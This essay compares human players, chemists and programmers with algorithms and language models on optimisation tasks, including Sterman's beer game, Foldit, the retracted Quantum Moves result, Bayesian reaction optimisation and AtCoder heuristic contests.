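The Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the beer game to teach management students. Unlike the newsvendor, who starts afresh each day, players of the beer game place orders that affect their stock for months. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill incoming orders and decide how much to order from the next stage up or, at the factory, how much to brew. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and an unfilled order costs $1.00 a week. Beer takes at least three or four weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. The players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

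In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a working paper published as an article two years later, Sterman (1987) analysed 11 games with 44 players, including students and senior executives. The only disturbance in each game was a rise in customer purchases from four cases a week to eight in week 5.

As stocks ran down, the players ordered more and more beer. It then arrived all at once, and orders slumped. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, although customers never bought more than eight. The growth of such swings from each stage of the supply chain to the next is known as the bullwhip effect. The average team's costs were ten times those of Sterman's benchmark.

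The benchmark was not the optimum, which was too complicated to compute, so the true gap could be even larger. Sterman used a simple ordering rule and searched by simulation for the settings that gave the lowest cost:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order),

with an order of zero if the result is negative. Here α is the share of a shortage that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. The best settings were α = 1 and β = 1, with expected demand held constant. In plain words, a player should order whatever brings the total of stock and beer on order up to a fixed level. Once a stage has reached that level, it only has to pass on the order it has just received, so the swings don't grow.

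Sterman then fitted the same rule to each player's actual orders. It accounted for 71% of the variation on average, and the average β was 0.34. Only five of the 44 players took more than two thirds of the beer on order into account. Sterman compares the others to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because he is still hungry. One factory manager had a β of zero and an α of about two thirds. A player with those values who is short of 30 cases orders an extra 20, then does so again in each of the next two weeks because nothing has arrived yet, which brings the extra orders to 60 cases.

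Carelessness contributed only a little to the players' costs. Sterman replaced the players with the rules he had fitted to their decisions. This removed the week-to-week inconsistency in their orders but kept their neglect of beer already on order, and costs fell by only about 5%. The players mostly blamed the customers. When asked after the game to draw customer demand, most sketched a wave that peaked somewhere between 12 and 40 cases, and some refused to believe the real figures.

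### Governing a town

The beer game has one number to minimise and one decision a week. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner built simulations closer to actual government, and described them for general readers in *The Logic of Failure* (1989). In one, 12 people each took charge of Tanaland, an invented East African region of farmers and herders. They could order many measures, including irrigation, fertiliser, hunting and medical care. The first measures usually worked, and people ate better and lived longer. In most cases, the population then outgrew the food supply and famine followed.

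In another simulation, 48 people each spent ten simulated years as mayor of Lohhausen, a small town with its own watch factory. They could change taxes, housing, jobs and how the factory was run. Their task was to look after the town's well-being, so they first had to decide what that meant. The results ranged from prosperous towns to towns in serious trouble.

The successful mayors made more decisions, asked more often why things happened, and tested their guesses before relying on them. The unsuccessful ones tended to drop a problem when it proved difficult and move to another, or to spend their time on a minor project they could handle. Conventional intelligence test scores did not predict who would succeed. These are only correlations, and a mayor whose town is failing has more reason to jump between emergencies.

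Lohhausen is the most open-ended of these tasks, so it is weak evidence about machines. To measure how far the mayors fell short of the best possible result, researchers would first have to choose a formula for well-being. The results show that some mayors did much better than others, but not how well the town could have been run.

### Language models as newsvendors

With the formula, a computer or anyone with a pocket calculator can solve the newsvendor problem at once. Language models are a more interesting test because, like the students, they receive the problem in words and have to find an approach. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave three models the wodget task for 15 rounds, without the formula. The table compares the models' average orders with those of the Duke students.

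| Who ordered | Cost 3 (best order 225) | Cost 9 (best order 75) |
|---|---|---|
| Students, first experiment | 177 | 134 |
| Students taught the formula | 187 | 142 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |

At a cost of 3, the two GPT models did about as well as the students. At a cost of 9, all three models did worse than ordering the average demand. Any regular order above 150 loses money at that cost, so GPT-4's average order would lose nearly 90 francs a round, while the students' average order would earn a little over 40.

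The models also chased demand much more than the students did. When the low-profit product came first, GPT-4o moved its order towards the latest demand after every one of its largest misses. The students did this after about 17% of theirs and usually left the order unchanged. In one round GPT-4o ordered 230 units when 75 was best, and gave an explanation about balancing profit against risk.

Liu and colleagues then included the formula in the instructions. GPT-4o became almost perfect, ordering 1,126 and 976 on average in the high range of demand, where the best orders were 1,125 and 975. GPT-4 sometimes worked out the right answer and then adjusted it. Liu and colleagues call this a "paradox of intelligence", in which the more sophisticated model overthinks. Three models that differ in many ways are weak evidence for such a general idea. All three were also old by the time the paper appeared,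 so the results are of little use for judging current models. They do show that a machine can have a human bias more strongly than people do.

### Language models in the beer game

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. In each game, four copies of a model played the four stages for 25 weeks. Each setup played 30 games with the same customer demand. The researchers compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students, who had played in 12 groups under the same conditions.

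| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Older models without special help incurred about twice the students' costs. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students', and those of Qwen-3 4B, a very small model, were 77% lower. The two percentages imply different student averages, about 5,900 and 6,900, so they are best read as approximate. With a spending limit and better information, the three newer models incurred costs 50% to 80% lower than the students'.

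Simple restrictions were surprisingly useful. A fixed budget, which stops a player from panicking and placing an enormous order, cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. All the models did better when they saw current customer demand, but the more advanced ones did worse with five weeks of history and an analysis of it than with the current figure alone.

Long and colleagues report that the models made the familiar mistakes of overreacting to backlogs and neglecting beer already on order. Even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, orders varied from game to game, most of all at the upper stages. To steady the orders, the researchers asked the model 10 or 100 times before each one and used the most common answer, but this made no real difference. Sterman had similarly found that making people consistent saved little when they followed a bad rule.

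Changing the rule did help when Long and colleagues trained Qwen-3 4B by reinforcement learning. Over many simulated games, training made the model more likely to repeat decisions that led to lower costs than comparable decisions in other games. Average cost fell by 40%, and the worst of the 30 games cost less than the average game had before training. The model had not simply memorised the test's jump in demand from four to eight cases a week, because the training games used random demand with averages of at least five.

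Long and colleagues compare the models with students and with each other, but not with a rule like Sterman's benchmark, so their results don't show how close 952 is to the lowest possible cost. If the Georgia Tech students were as far above such a benchmark as Sterman's players were, Qwen-3 4B's costs were two to three times those of the simple rule before training and about one and a half times afterwards. This is a rough guess, because the two studies differ in length and players. But it suggests that someone who wants to keep costs low should try the one-line rule before a language model.

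### Letting the model write the rule

A language model can also set up the problem and leave the arithmetic to other software. One system in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) used a language model to interpret the situation and an optimiser to calculate the orders. Over 70 randomly generated stock problems, its costs were on average 32% lower than those of GPT-4o working alone, and GPT-4o's costs were still higher when it was given all the figures directly. GPT-4o once recommended waiting until stock fell to 89 units and then ordering enough to raise it to 80, which is impossible.

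In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an ordering rule for a shop whose customers go elsewhere when the shelf is empty. Sterman's rule tends to order too much in such a shop, because some future customers will leave without using up any stock. The model's rule estimates how much usable stock will remain just before the new order arrives, then orders up to a target with an adjustment for uncertainty. Without that adjustment, the rule is the same as one that specialists had already published, so the model may have reproduced most of it from training data, though the rule is useful to the shopkeeper either way.

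Rules also fail when their assumptions are wrong. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a formula that recommended ordering no more of a strap top because it counted 936 units as on hand or on the way. Many of those units had been lost. A language model excluded them, estimated the usable figure at 390, and ordered 210. The formula's mistake was the opposite of the beer players'. In another case from the paper, demand was 122, 121 and 145 after a period at about 100. A model treated the rise as a lasting shift and increased its forecast to 145–150, but the rise was noise. These are single examples, so they don't show whether corrections like the first are more common than mistakes like the second.

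### Were the players given a fair chance?

The obvious objection to all these experiments is that they compared beginners who were not told the rules with an algorithm that was given the rules or unlimited practice.

This objection has little force against the newsvendor results, because the experiment gave the students all the information that the formula uses. Some of them had also been taught the formula a year earlier, though they may have forgotten it.

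In the beer game, Sterman's benchmark used only the information that each player had, but he chose its settings by simulating the game with the actual jump in demand. The players had one attempt and didn't know the jump was coming. Part of the tenfold difference therefore comes from hindsight, but probably not most of it, because the players' main mistake was forgetting orders they had placed themselves. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told all the players how likely each level of demand was, and the swings still appeared. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that, in the same study, letting players see each other's stock reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

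When Fu and Gonzalez had people play the beer game repeatedly, the players improved significantly, contrary to the earlier view that people can't learn such systems. Sterman's players had only one game of about 36 simulated weeks, and an order's effects are hard to recognise when they appear a month later, mixed with the effects of everyone else's orders. The executives in his sample were experienced managers but new to the game. Sterman suspected that the real-world equivalent of forgetting what is on order occurs across whole markets, where each builder or manufacturer can't see how much its competitors have already started. He did not believe that individual managers forget their own orders.

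Language models that had no practice games are the fairest comparison with the students, because they got the same local information. But the models may have already learned about the beer game and its jump in demand from four to eight cases, since both have been in textbooks for decades. Students could have read about the game too, though probably fewer of them had.

The trained model learned from the experience of all four stages at once, in a simulator where mistakes had no real consequences. Most companies could not give a model this advantage. Long and colleagues also trained a separate model for each stage on that stage's own costs, as independent firms would have to do, but orders became only slightly steadier and the extreme ones remained.

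## Scientific puzzle games: players and chemists against algorithms

Most people in the experiments so far were beginners working on invented problems. Some research groups have turned real scientific problems into games and invited the public to play. Two of these games, Foldit and Quantum Moves, became famous as examples of people beating algorithms. The Foldit result held up against the software of its time, but the Quantum Moves result was retracted.

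### Folding proteins by hand

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The natural shape almost always has a lower energy than any other, so predicting it is a minimisation problem. A computer can estimate the energy of any proposed shape, but even a small protein's shape depends on about 1,000 variables. Atoms that come too close repel each other strongly, so a shape that is nearly right can still have a high estimated energy.

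Rosetta, a program developed by the biochemist David Baker and his colleagues, searches for low-energy protein shapes partly by making random changes and accepting or rejecting each one according to the resulting energy. Volunteers ran the program on their home computers and could watch the search on a screen saver. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker*, Baker recalls that some wrote to say that the computer was folding the proteins badly and that they could do better.

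*Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game* (Cooper, Khatib and colleagues, 2010) describes how Foldit worked. A player's score was the Rosetta energy with its sign reversed, so lower energy meant more points. Players could pull on the chain, rotate a coiled section, tie two parts together with "rubber bands" or freeze a part in place. The screen marked clashing atoms, empty cavities and water-repelling parts that stuck out when they belonged inside. Players could also run simplified versions of Rosetta's own routines, such as "wiggle", which adjusts the chain to lower its energy. The contest was therefore between Rosetta alone and people who had Rosetta's tools.

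The test used ten proteins. Neither their structures nor those of related proteins were public yet. Both sides started from the same models. Cooper and colleagues compared the best-scoring player's model with the best-scoring model from Rosetta's "rebuild and refine" procedure. The table gives the typical distance between each model's backbone and the real one, in ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre).

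| Outcome | Players' error (Å) | Rosetta's error (Å) |
|---|---|---|
| Players better | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| Players better | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Players better | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Players better | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Players better | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| About level | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| About level | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| About level | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Rosetta better | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Rosetta better | 10.6 | 5.7 |

The players won five, drew three and lost two. Their average error was almost the same as Rosetta's (4.4 Å against 4.5 Å), mostly because of the last protein, where both models were basically wrong. The main evidence for the players is in the first two rows, where they came close to the real structure and Rosetta didn't.

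### Making the score worse first

In the first-row puzzle, two neighbouring strands of the protein had swapped places, and the starting model was 4.3 Å from the real structure. To swap them back, a player had to pull much of the structure apart, which raised its energy. Cooper and colleagues plotted two hours of the top player's work. The energy rose while the player moved the strand into place, then fell well below its starting value.

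Rosetta's search also produced some partly swapped shapes, but it dropped them because their energy was too high. Its best-scoring model was slightly further from the real structure than the starting model.

Simulated annealing also accepts worse solutions for a while, but at random. The successful Foldit players accepted a loss on purpose because they could see what it would allow them to do next. The people who packed knapsacks were reluctant to do this, and only 8% of the Foldit players swapped the strands correctly. The result therefore shows that the best of a large crowd can do this, which is a weaker claim than that a typical person can.

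Players did worse when they started from a fully stretched-out chain, as in one of the two puzzles they lost. The tools were good enough to reach the right shape, but players had trouble getting there from a start so different from it. They were better at repairing a partly correct structure. In the puzzle in the second row, they were given ten Rosetta models, picked the one closest to the real structure and improved it. Rosetta started with the same ten and did not get as close.

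### From recipes to AlphaFold

Foldit players could also save sequences of moves as "recipes" and share them. In 2011 Khatib and colleagues reported that one popular recipe, Blue Fuse, closely resembled an unpublished procedure that Rosetta's developers had worked out independently. Blue Fuse repeatedly weakened and restored the repulsion between atoms, which gave the chain room to rearrange. The method did better than earlier published ones.

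Players still worked by hand even when they had recipes. *Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists* describes how players fitted proteins into blurry microscope images. The winning players generally folded the protein by hand first and ran recipes towards the end. They finished models for all four datasets in less than 48 hours.

In predicting structures, however, DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 overtook both the players and the 2010 version of Rosetta. In a blind contest in 2020, it predicted backbones with a median error of about 1 Å. The players' best result in their blind test was 1.4 Å. The proteins were different, so this isn't a direct comparison, but AlphaFold 2 routinely achieved what the players had achieved once or twice in ten attempts. It had learned what proteins look like from many solved structures, so it did not need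 to search the energy landscape as Rosetta did.

By then Foldit had moved on to designing new proteins. According to *Recent advances in de novo protein design*, players produced more than ten million models, and the game's developers tested 146 of the best in the laboratory. Of these, 56 folded properly. The developers determined the structures of four, and all four closely matched the players' models. That is a good success rate for amateurs, but it doesn't show whether a program would have done better.

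*Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* (2016) reports a direct contest on a related task, building a model of a protein from X-ray measurements. A team of Foldit players produced a more accurate model than trained crystallographers, students and automatic programs, once the organisers had left out the disordered parts. The contest covered only one protein, but players have since improved existing models of other crystal structures. *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (2025) presents their success as a reminder of what people can still add alongside new AI tools. A stronger test would give the same models to the best current software and compare the improvements.

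### Quantum Moves and the claim of 2016

Quantum Moves came from ScienceAtHome, a project at Aarhus University in Denmark. In its best-known level, a focused laser beam called an optical tweezer holds an atom, shown on screen as liquid in a hollow. The player moves a second tweezer to the atom and tries to carry the liquid back without spilling it. A solution lists the position and strength of the second tweezer at every moment. The score, called fidelity, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the atom's final state matches the target. Less time makes the task harder, so the researchers looked for the shortest duration at which a solution could still score 0.999.

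In 2016 the team claimed in *Nature* that players succeed "where purely numerical optimization fails". Players couldn't move the tweezer precisely enough by hand to reach 0.999, so a program refined their attempts. The team compared the results with those of KASS, a program that started from random solutions. KASS reportedly made 2,400 runs of six hours each, or 600 days of computing, and did much worse. The team also used the players' solutions to build HILO, a simpler method with only a few settings to adjust, and it did best of all.

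### A search that takes seconds

The physicist Dries Sels doubted the claim and tried one of the simplest forms of local search. As Sels (2017), in *Can math beat gamers in Quantum Moves?*, describes it, a solution might have 40 time steps, with 128 possible tweezer positions at each. The program then does the following:

1. It picks a random position for every time step.
2. It goes through the steps in random order. At each one, it tries all 128 positions while leaving the other 39 steps alone, and keeps the best.
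3. It repeats step 2 until a whole round changes nothing.

Each round required 40 × 128 = 5,120 scores and took a few seconds on a laptop. Many of the 100 random starts settled within about four rounds, and the slowest took 22. They ended at different local optima, but at this very short duration all the final scores lay between 0.5311 and 0.5364, so it hardly mattered which one the search reached.

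Sels also estimated the shortest possible duration with ordinary mechanics. A tweezer of depth A and width σ can pull with a force of at most A/(σ√e). Suppose it carries an atom of mass m over a distance L in time T, along a smooth path that starts and ends at rest. On the path Sels chose, the acceleration reaches 6L/T². If mass times acceleration may not exceed the greatest force, then T must be at least

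√(6 m L σ √e / A).

With the game's values, this comes to between 0.09 and 0.10, where the scores from the numerical search rise steeply. The formula contains nothing from quantum physics. Sels suggests that this is why people played quite well, since they already understand how to move a liquid quickly without spilling it. The published version of his analysis, *Stochastic gradient ascent outperforms gamers in the Quantum Moves game* (2018), reports that the simple search beat all the players.

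Allan Grønlund, a computer scientist at Aarhus, then wrote his own version of the search and got the same results. In *Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves* (Grønlund, 2019), he also tested two standard methods. One was gradient ascent, which changes all the settings at once in the direction that raises the score fastest. The other was Krotov's method, on which KASS was based. Both started from random solutions, took about 1,000 iterations and beat every player. KASS's weaker performance was therefore unexplained, since it should have done about as well as Grønlund's version of Krotov's method.

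Two members of the ScienceAtHome team replied in October 2019 with *(Of course) algorithms beat gamers at solving quantum control problems* (Mølmer and Sherson, 2019). They argued that their earlier paper had never presented the players' own solutions as highly accurate. They said its main finding was that these solutions gave algorithms a good starting point or suggested simpler ways to describe the problem. This would have been a reasonable defence if KASS had been working properly.

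### One wrong sign

Grønlund had asked the team for its code and received it almost half a year later. In December 2019 he found the error, which he describes in *Explaining the poor performance of the KASS algorithm implementation* (Grønlund, 2020). A formula for the effect of changing the tweezer's strength had an extra minus sign. KASS therefore searched for the worst strength instead of the best, and gradually switched the tweezer off. When Grønlund corrected only this sign, KASS did about as well as the other standard methods and better than all the players.

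The same error should have ruined the players' solutions when the program refined them, but it didn't, because the team had refined those with a different version of KASS that barely changed the tweezer's strength. The players had used strong tweezers, while the random solutions began with weak ones. In Grønlund's account, the players' contribution was learning to set the strength high.

The 2016 paper also credited players with two strategies, one in which the tweezer stops just short of the atom and another in which it goes past. Grønlund plotted the players' original solutions and found that practically all of them stopped short. The second strategy had appeared only during refinement, when the program changed the tweezer's path to compensate for the tweezer's strength, which it couldn't adjust.

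Mølmer and Sherson withdrew their reply on 16 December 2019, and *Nature* retracted the original paper in July 2020.

### Roughly level or clearly beaten?

The two sides still describe the corrected result differently. Grønlund concludes that algorithms win by a massive margin. In *A mistake in numerical codes causes retraction of our Nature paper*, ScienceAtHome accepts the error but says the corrected algorithm is "roughly on par" with the results people and computers had achieved together. Grønlund's own figures help explain the disagreement.

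| Method | Shortest duration with a score of 0.999 |
|---|---|
| KASS with the wrong sign | 0.29 |
| Players' solutions, refined by a program | 0.20 |
| Gradient ascent from random starts | 0.20 |
| HILO, the method built from players' solutions | 0.176 |
| Krotov's method, from KASS's random starts | 0.176 |
| Sels's simple search | 0.16 |

If the human result is what players did by hand, the algorithms clearly did better. If it is what players and a program did together, two of the standard methods match it, as ScienceAtHome maintains. Sels's search did better than everything else. Grønlund let it use a slightly stronger tweezer (160 units instead of 150), but by Sels's formula that should shorten the duration by only about 3%, so the search would still win at equal strength. Both readings contradict the claim that people succeed where numerical optimisation fails.

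ScienceAtHome now says that the problem was not computationally hard and that the game did not steer players towards the problem's most difficult part. The group released a sequel with a built-in optimiser in December 2018. Early results suggested that players using the optimiser could match optimisation run by experts. The group reported only "cautious optimism" that players add something algorithms lack.

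### Fifty chemists and 1,728 reactions

Game players are usually amateurs, so their results don't show how professionals would compare. In *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis*, Shields, Stevens and colleagues (2021) tested chemists who choose reaction conditions as part of their work. The reaction was a step in making a drug candidate at Bristol-Myers Squibb. The chemists could vary the base, solvent, temperature, concentration and ligand (a molecule that attaches to the metal catalyst and alters its behaviour), which gave 1,728 combinations. The researchers had already run every combination in the laboratory, so they knew the best yield and could give the chemists and the algorithm the same result for the same choice.

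Fifty people took part, including chemists and engineers from the company and students, postdoctoral researchers and faculty from four universities. Each could choose five experiments at a time, for up to 20 batches, and could use their own knowledge but no books or websites. The algorithm, Bayesian optimisation, began with five random experiments, and Shields and colleagues ran it 50 times from different random starts.

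The chemists did significantly better in the first batch, as expected, because the algorithm was choosing at random. After the fifth batch, or 25 experiments, the algorithm was ahead on average. It typically found the best yield within ten batches, and all 50 of its runs eventually found it. Of the 50 people, 28 came within 1% of the best yield and 32 came within 5%.

Only three combinations gave a full yield, and all three used the same unusual ligand. Shields and colleagues suggest that experts may prefer ligands that have worked in similar reactions. That habit would help in the first batch but do harm later if the best ligand is unfamiliar. Even so, the experts did far better than chance, since a hundred combinations picked at random would include one of the best three only about 16% of the time.

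Many players stopped before their 20 batches were up, often because they thought they had found the best conditions. They might have improved if they had continued, which makes the comparison less fair. Shields and colleagues therefore also calculated an upper limit on the players' performance by assuming that everyone who stopped early would have reached a 100% yield in the next batch. Even then, the players' average performance was not significantly different from the algorithm's.

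The researchers also tried letting chemists choose the first batch and the algorithm choose the rest. The chemists' choices gave the algorithm a better start than random choices did, but the advantage soon disappeared.

A referee whose report appears in the *Peer Review File* (2021) objected that the test was too easy to be realistic. Chemists may face millions of possible combinations, and such an algorithm is meant to avoid testing them all, yet the researchers had already tested every combination in their study. This is a good objection to claims about chemistry in general. But measuring everything first is a great advantage when comparing people with an algorithm, because otherwise nobody would know how far either was from the best yield.

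The grid also kept the chemists from suggesting anything that wasn't on it, such as a thirteenth ligand. Players aren't limited to a list in Drugit, a version of Foldit for designing small drug molecules. *Drugit* (2025) reports that players suggested several thousand molecules over ten rounds. Computer screening and a panel of experts narrowed these down, and chemists made and tested some of those that remained. One molecule attached to its target protein in the way the player had intended. So an amateur can have a usable idea when the options aren't listed in advance. To find out whether players' suggestions are better than a program's, we'd have to put the program's through the same screening.

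### Checking the machine before crediting the people

Players of Quantum Moves beat the KASS algorithm by so much that the result should have raised suspicion. KASS took hundreds of days on a problem that a laptop could solve in minutes. According to Grønlund, a simple plot of its output would have shown the tweezer fading away. ScienceAtHome regrets not running several small tests that could have revealed the error before publication. Running a second standard algorithm would also have revealed it. The team had tried other approaches and reported that KASS was the best, but the 2016 paper did not discuss gradient ascent, which physicists had used on such problems for a decade.

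The Foldit result is more convincing partly because Rosetta's own developers, who knew how to run it properly, took part in the study. More importantly, the researchers could see that Rosetta went wrong when it discarded the partly swapped shapes. This specific reason for the failure is much harder to dismiss than a large margin, which can come from a bug. Still, the result only shows that people beat one procedure, and someone could have written another that kept such shapes for longer.

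When a machine wins, the human side needs the same check. If Shields and colleagues had reported only the raw averages, a reader could have blamed the chemists' loss on many of them stopping early.

### The designers' share

Designers also make the problem easier before players receive it. Foldit's designers removed parts of the protein that got in the way, coloured the regions most in need of repair, and kept changing the tools after watching what good players did. ScienceAtHome's researchers let the public adjust a real experiment in their laboratory. Afterwards, they suspected that players did well because the interface made a different kind of exploration the obvious thing to try, and that the interface's designers had already solved much of the challenge.

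Algorithms get this kind of help as well. Shields and colleagues tuned theirs on six earlier reactions and represented each ingredient by its calculated chemical properties, so the algorithm could treat similar molecules as likely to behave similarly. They said it began without any knowledge of the reaction, but this is true only of the reaction's results. Chemists had also chosen the 1,728 combinations available to both the algorithm and the human players.

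An experiment could separate the players' skill from the designers'. Half the players would see the usual picture of the atom as a liquid, and the other half would see only a list of tweezer positions and a score. If the second group did much worse, the designers would deserve most of the credit for the players' success.

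## Contests and mathematical searches scored automatically

In the scientific games, specialists wrote the programs that competed with people. Language models can now write such programs, and a computer can score thousands of their attempts in an afternoon. Board games were the first tests of this method against skilled people, and programming contests and unsolved problems in mathematics have since become the main ones.

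### Chess and Go

A chess program can't follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. It scored them with a formula that engineers and grandmasters had built by hand. Nobody managed to write a good formula for Go, where a player typically has some 250 legal moves, against about 35 in chess. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, instead used a neural network that had learned from millions of positions to estimate each side's chance of winning. A second network picked the moves worth examining.

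The best chess programs have since adopted learned evaluators too. Rating lists put them at around 3,600, which implies an expected score of about 0.98 per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, up from 0.94 for Komodo in 2016. This estimate is rough because programs earn these ratings mostly by playing each other. In Go, professionals no longer have a realistic chance in normal play, but learned evaluators can have blind spots. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in 14 of 15 games by slowly surrounding groups of stones that its network scored as safe. Researchers had found this weakness by training another program to beat KataGo.

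### Contests with no known best answer

AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs contests in which every entrant receives the same NP-hard problem, often modelled on logistics or factory planning. Entrants have between four hours and two weeks to write a program that finds good solutions. Usually nobody knows the best possible score, so the results rank the entrants but don't show how far each one is from the optimum. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), the ranking during the contest is provisional, and AtCoder then runs each entrant's last program on new inputs, so entrants gain nothing by tuning their programs to the quirks of the original inputs.

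Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) describes such a problem as "an open-ended task". It is open-ended because a better solution may always exist, but it is still bounded because the organisers supply the rules and an automatic score. Entrants never have to decide what the production plan is for or whether the factory should make something else.

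In May 2025 ALE-Agent, an AI agent built by the Japanese start-up Sakana AI, came 21st among more than 1,000 people in one of these contests, according to the company's paper *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* (2025).

That July, an OpenAI model competed in AtCoder's annual final, to which AtCoder invites about a dozen of the world's best entrants. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee, won with about 1.81 trillion points to the model's 1.65 trillion, a lead of 9.5%. The model beat all the other human finalists. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model ran for ten hours without help and that Dębiak overtook it at the last moment.

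The conditions were only partly fair. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reports that everyone used identical hardware and had to wait five minutes between submissions, though the hardware rule almost certainly did not cover the servers that ran the model. Dębiak had barely slept during three days of contests, and GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* (2025) quotes him as "completely exhausted" by the end.

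### A win for $1,300

ALE-Agent won a contest for the first time on 14 December 2025, finishing ahead of 804 people. Entrants had four hours to write a program that plans production over 500 steps. The program had to choose when to invest in machines that make apples, in machines that build those machines, and so on. Sakana AI puts the total cost at about $1,300, which paid for 4,773 calls to two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agent submitted nothing for the first two hours, then immediately took first place. It traded the lead with the eventual runner-up for half an hour and stayed ahead from then on.

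Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem and ranks 24th in the world in these contests, had expected it to be difficult for language models. He thought a high score would require insight into the greedy part of the solution, which builds the first plan. After reading the agent's logs, he still thought people had done that part better. The agent gained its advantage in the second part, where simulated annealing improves the plan. Its program could make small changes, such as swapping two steps, but it could also rebuild a large part of the plan in one move, which let the search escape a poor overall strategy. The agent also wrote many small speed-ups that a person would not have time to write in four hours.

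Sakana AI says the agent discovered a novel algorithm. This seems generous, since the company also says the program had the structure people would normally use, a greedy construction followed by annealing. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contests at AtCoder, points out that the human runner-up also used large moves, though he thinks the agent's were more varied and went beyond what the organisers expected. Nochide's explanation is that the agent could try far more versions than any person has time for.

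One win is also weak evidence of general strength. ALE-Agent's overall rating is equivalent to 66th place among active users. CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) reports that the agent placed between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests. The rating may slightly understate the agent's strength, because CNews explains that a bad result never lowers a rating, which probably favours people who have entered many contests.

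### Two days on a problem chosen to suit people

For the final in July 2026, the organisers picked a problem they hoped would help people, and gave the finalists two days with a break overnight. The Korean journalist 안 describes it in *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?* as a puzzle about stage lighting. The stage was a 20 × 20 grid that could hold mirrors, beam splitters and light-absorbing blocks. Entrants had to produce 100 given levels of brightness, such as 0.214 and 0.731, with at most 200 changes to the components. Rebuilding the stage for each level would soon use up the changes, so a good program had to find a layout that could produce many levels with very few changes.

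A person led briefly on the second day, but OpenAI's system won with nearly the maximum of 50 billion points, about seven times the best human score. The system's result must therefore have been close to the best possible. The factor of seven is harder to interpret because it depends on how the organisers converted errors in brightness into points. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

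Before this final, people seemed to gain on machines when they had more time. Iwata had noticed that ALE-Agent did best in short contests, and Dębiak had won late in a ten-hour one. The 2026 result counts against this idea, at least for contests of up to two days, but doesn't refute it, because OpenAI entered a much stronger model than the year before.

The final also had a division for problems with exact answers, where a program must be both correct and fast. OpenAI's system solved all five problems in seven hours and scored 8,300 points. The best of the 12 people scored 4,300, and all 12 failed to solve the same two problems. The system needed nearly six hours and five wrong submissions before it solved the last problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI sponsored the event and that the system had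 no internet access. It describes the system as a model similar to GPT-5.6 with a small program that let it use more computing on each problem.

Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reports that a specially trained system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. The system worked under the students' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The best student scored 498.27. On the previous year's problems, a smaller model scored 130 before special training and 291 after it. When it could also generate many programs, evaluate them and revise them, it scored 468. This process therefore added slightly more points than the training did.

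### How a language model and a scorer work together

DeepMind built two systems around this cycle, FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025. Both carry out a kind of local search, but the candidates are computer programs, and a language model proposes the changes. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain the procedure. On the delivery round it would work as follows:

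1. A person writes an evaluator and a simple first program. The program looks for short tours for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and the evaluator scores it by the length of the best tour it finds.
2. The system shows the language model some of the best programs so far, along with any advice from the user, and the model writes a changed version.
3. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it.
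4. The system adds high-scoring versions to its collection and returns to step 2. It may do this thousands of times.

The model could also propose tours directly, but one call to a language model takes far longer than reversing part of a tour, so ordinary local search would try many more tours in the same time. But a program that the model writes in a single call can try millions of tours in its 100 seconds. Each new program can also start from the best tour found so far, and is then scored on how much it improves that tour. Programs that search widely tend to do best at first, and programs that make fine adjustments tend to do best later. This can produce a chain of specialised programs that no one would have written as a single method.

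When a mathematician wants a general rule instead of one good solution, the program must construct a solution directly for any size of problem, and the evaluator averages its scores over many sizes. Searching among programs also helps because many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions, while the countless mediocre ones that trap a local search often don't.

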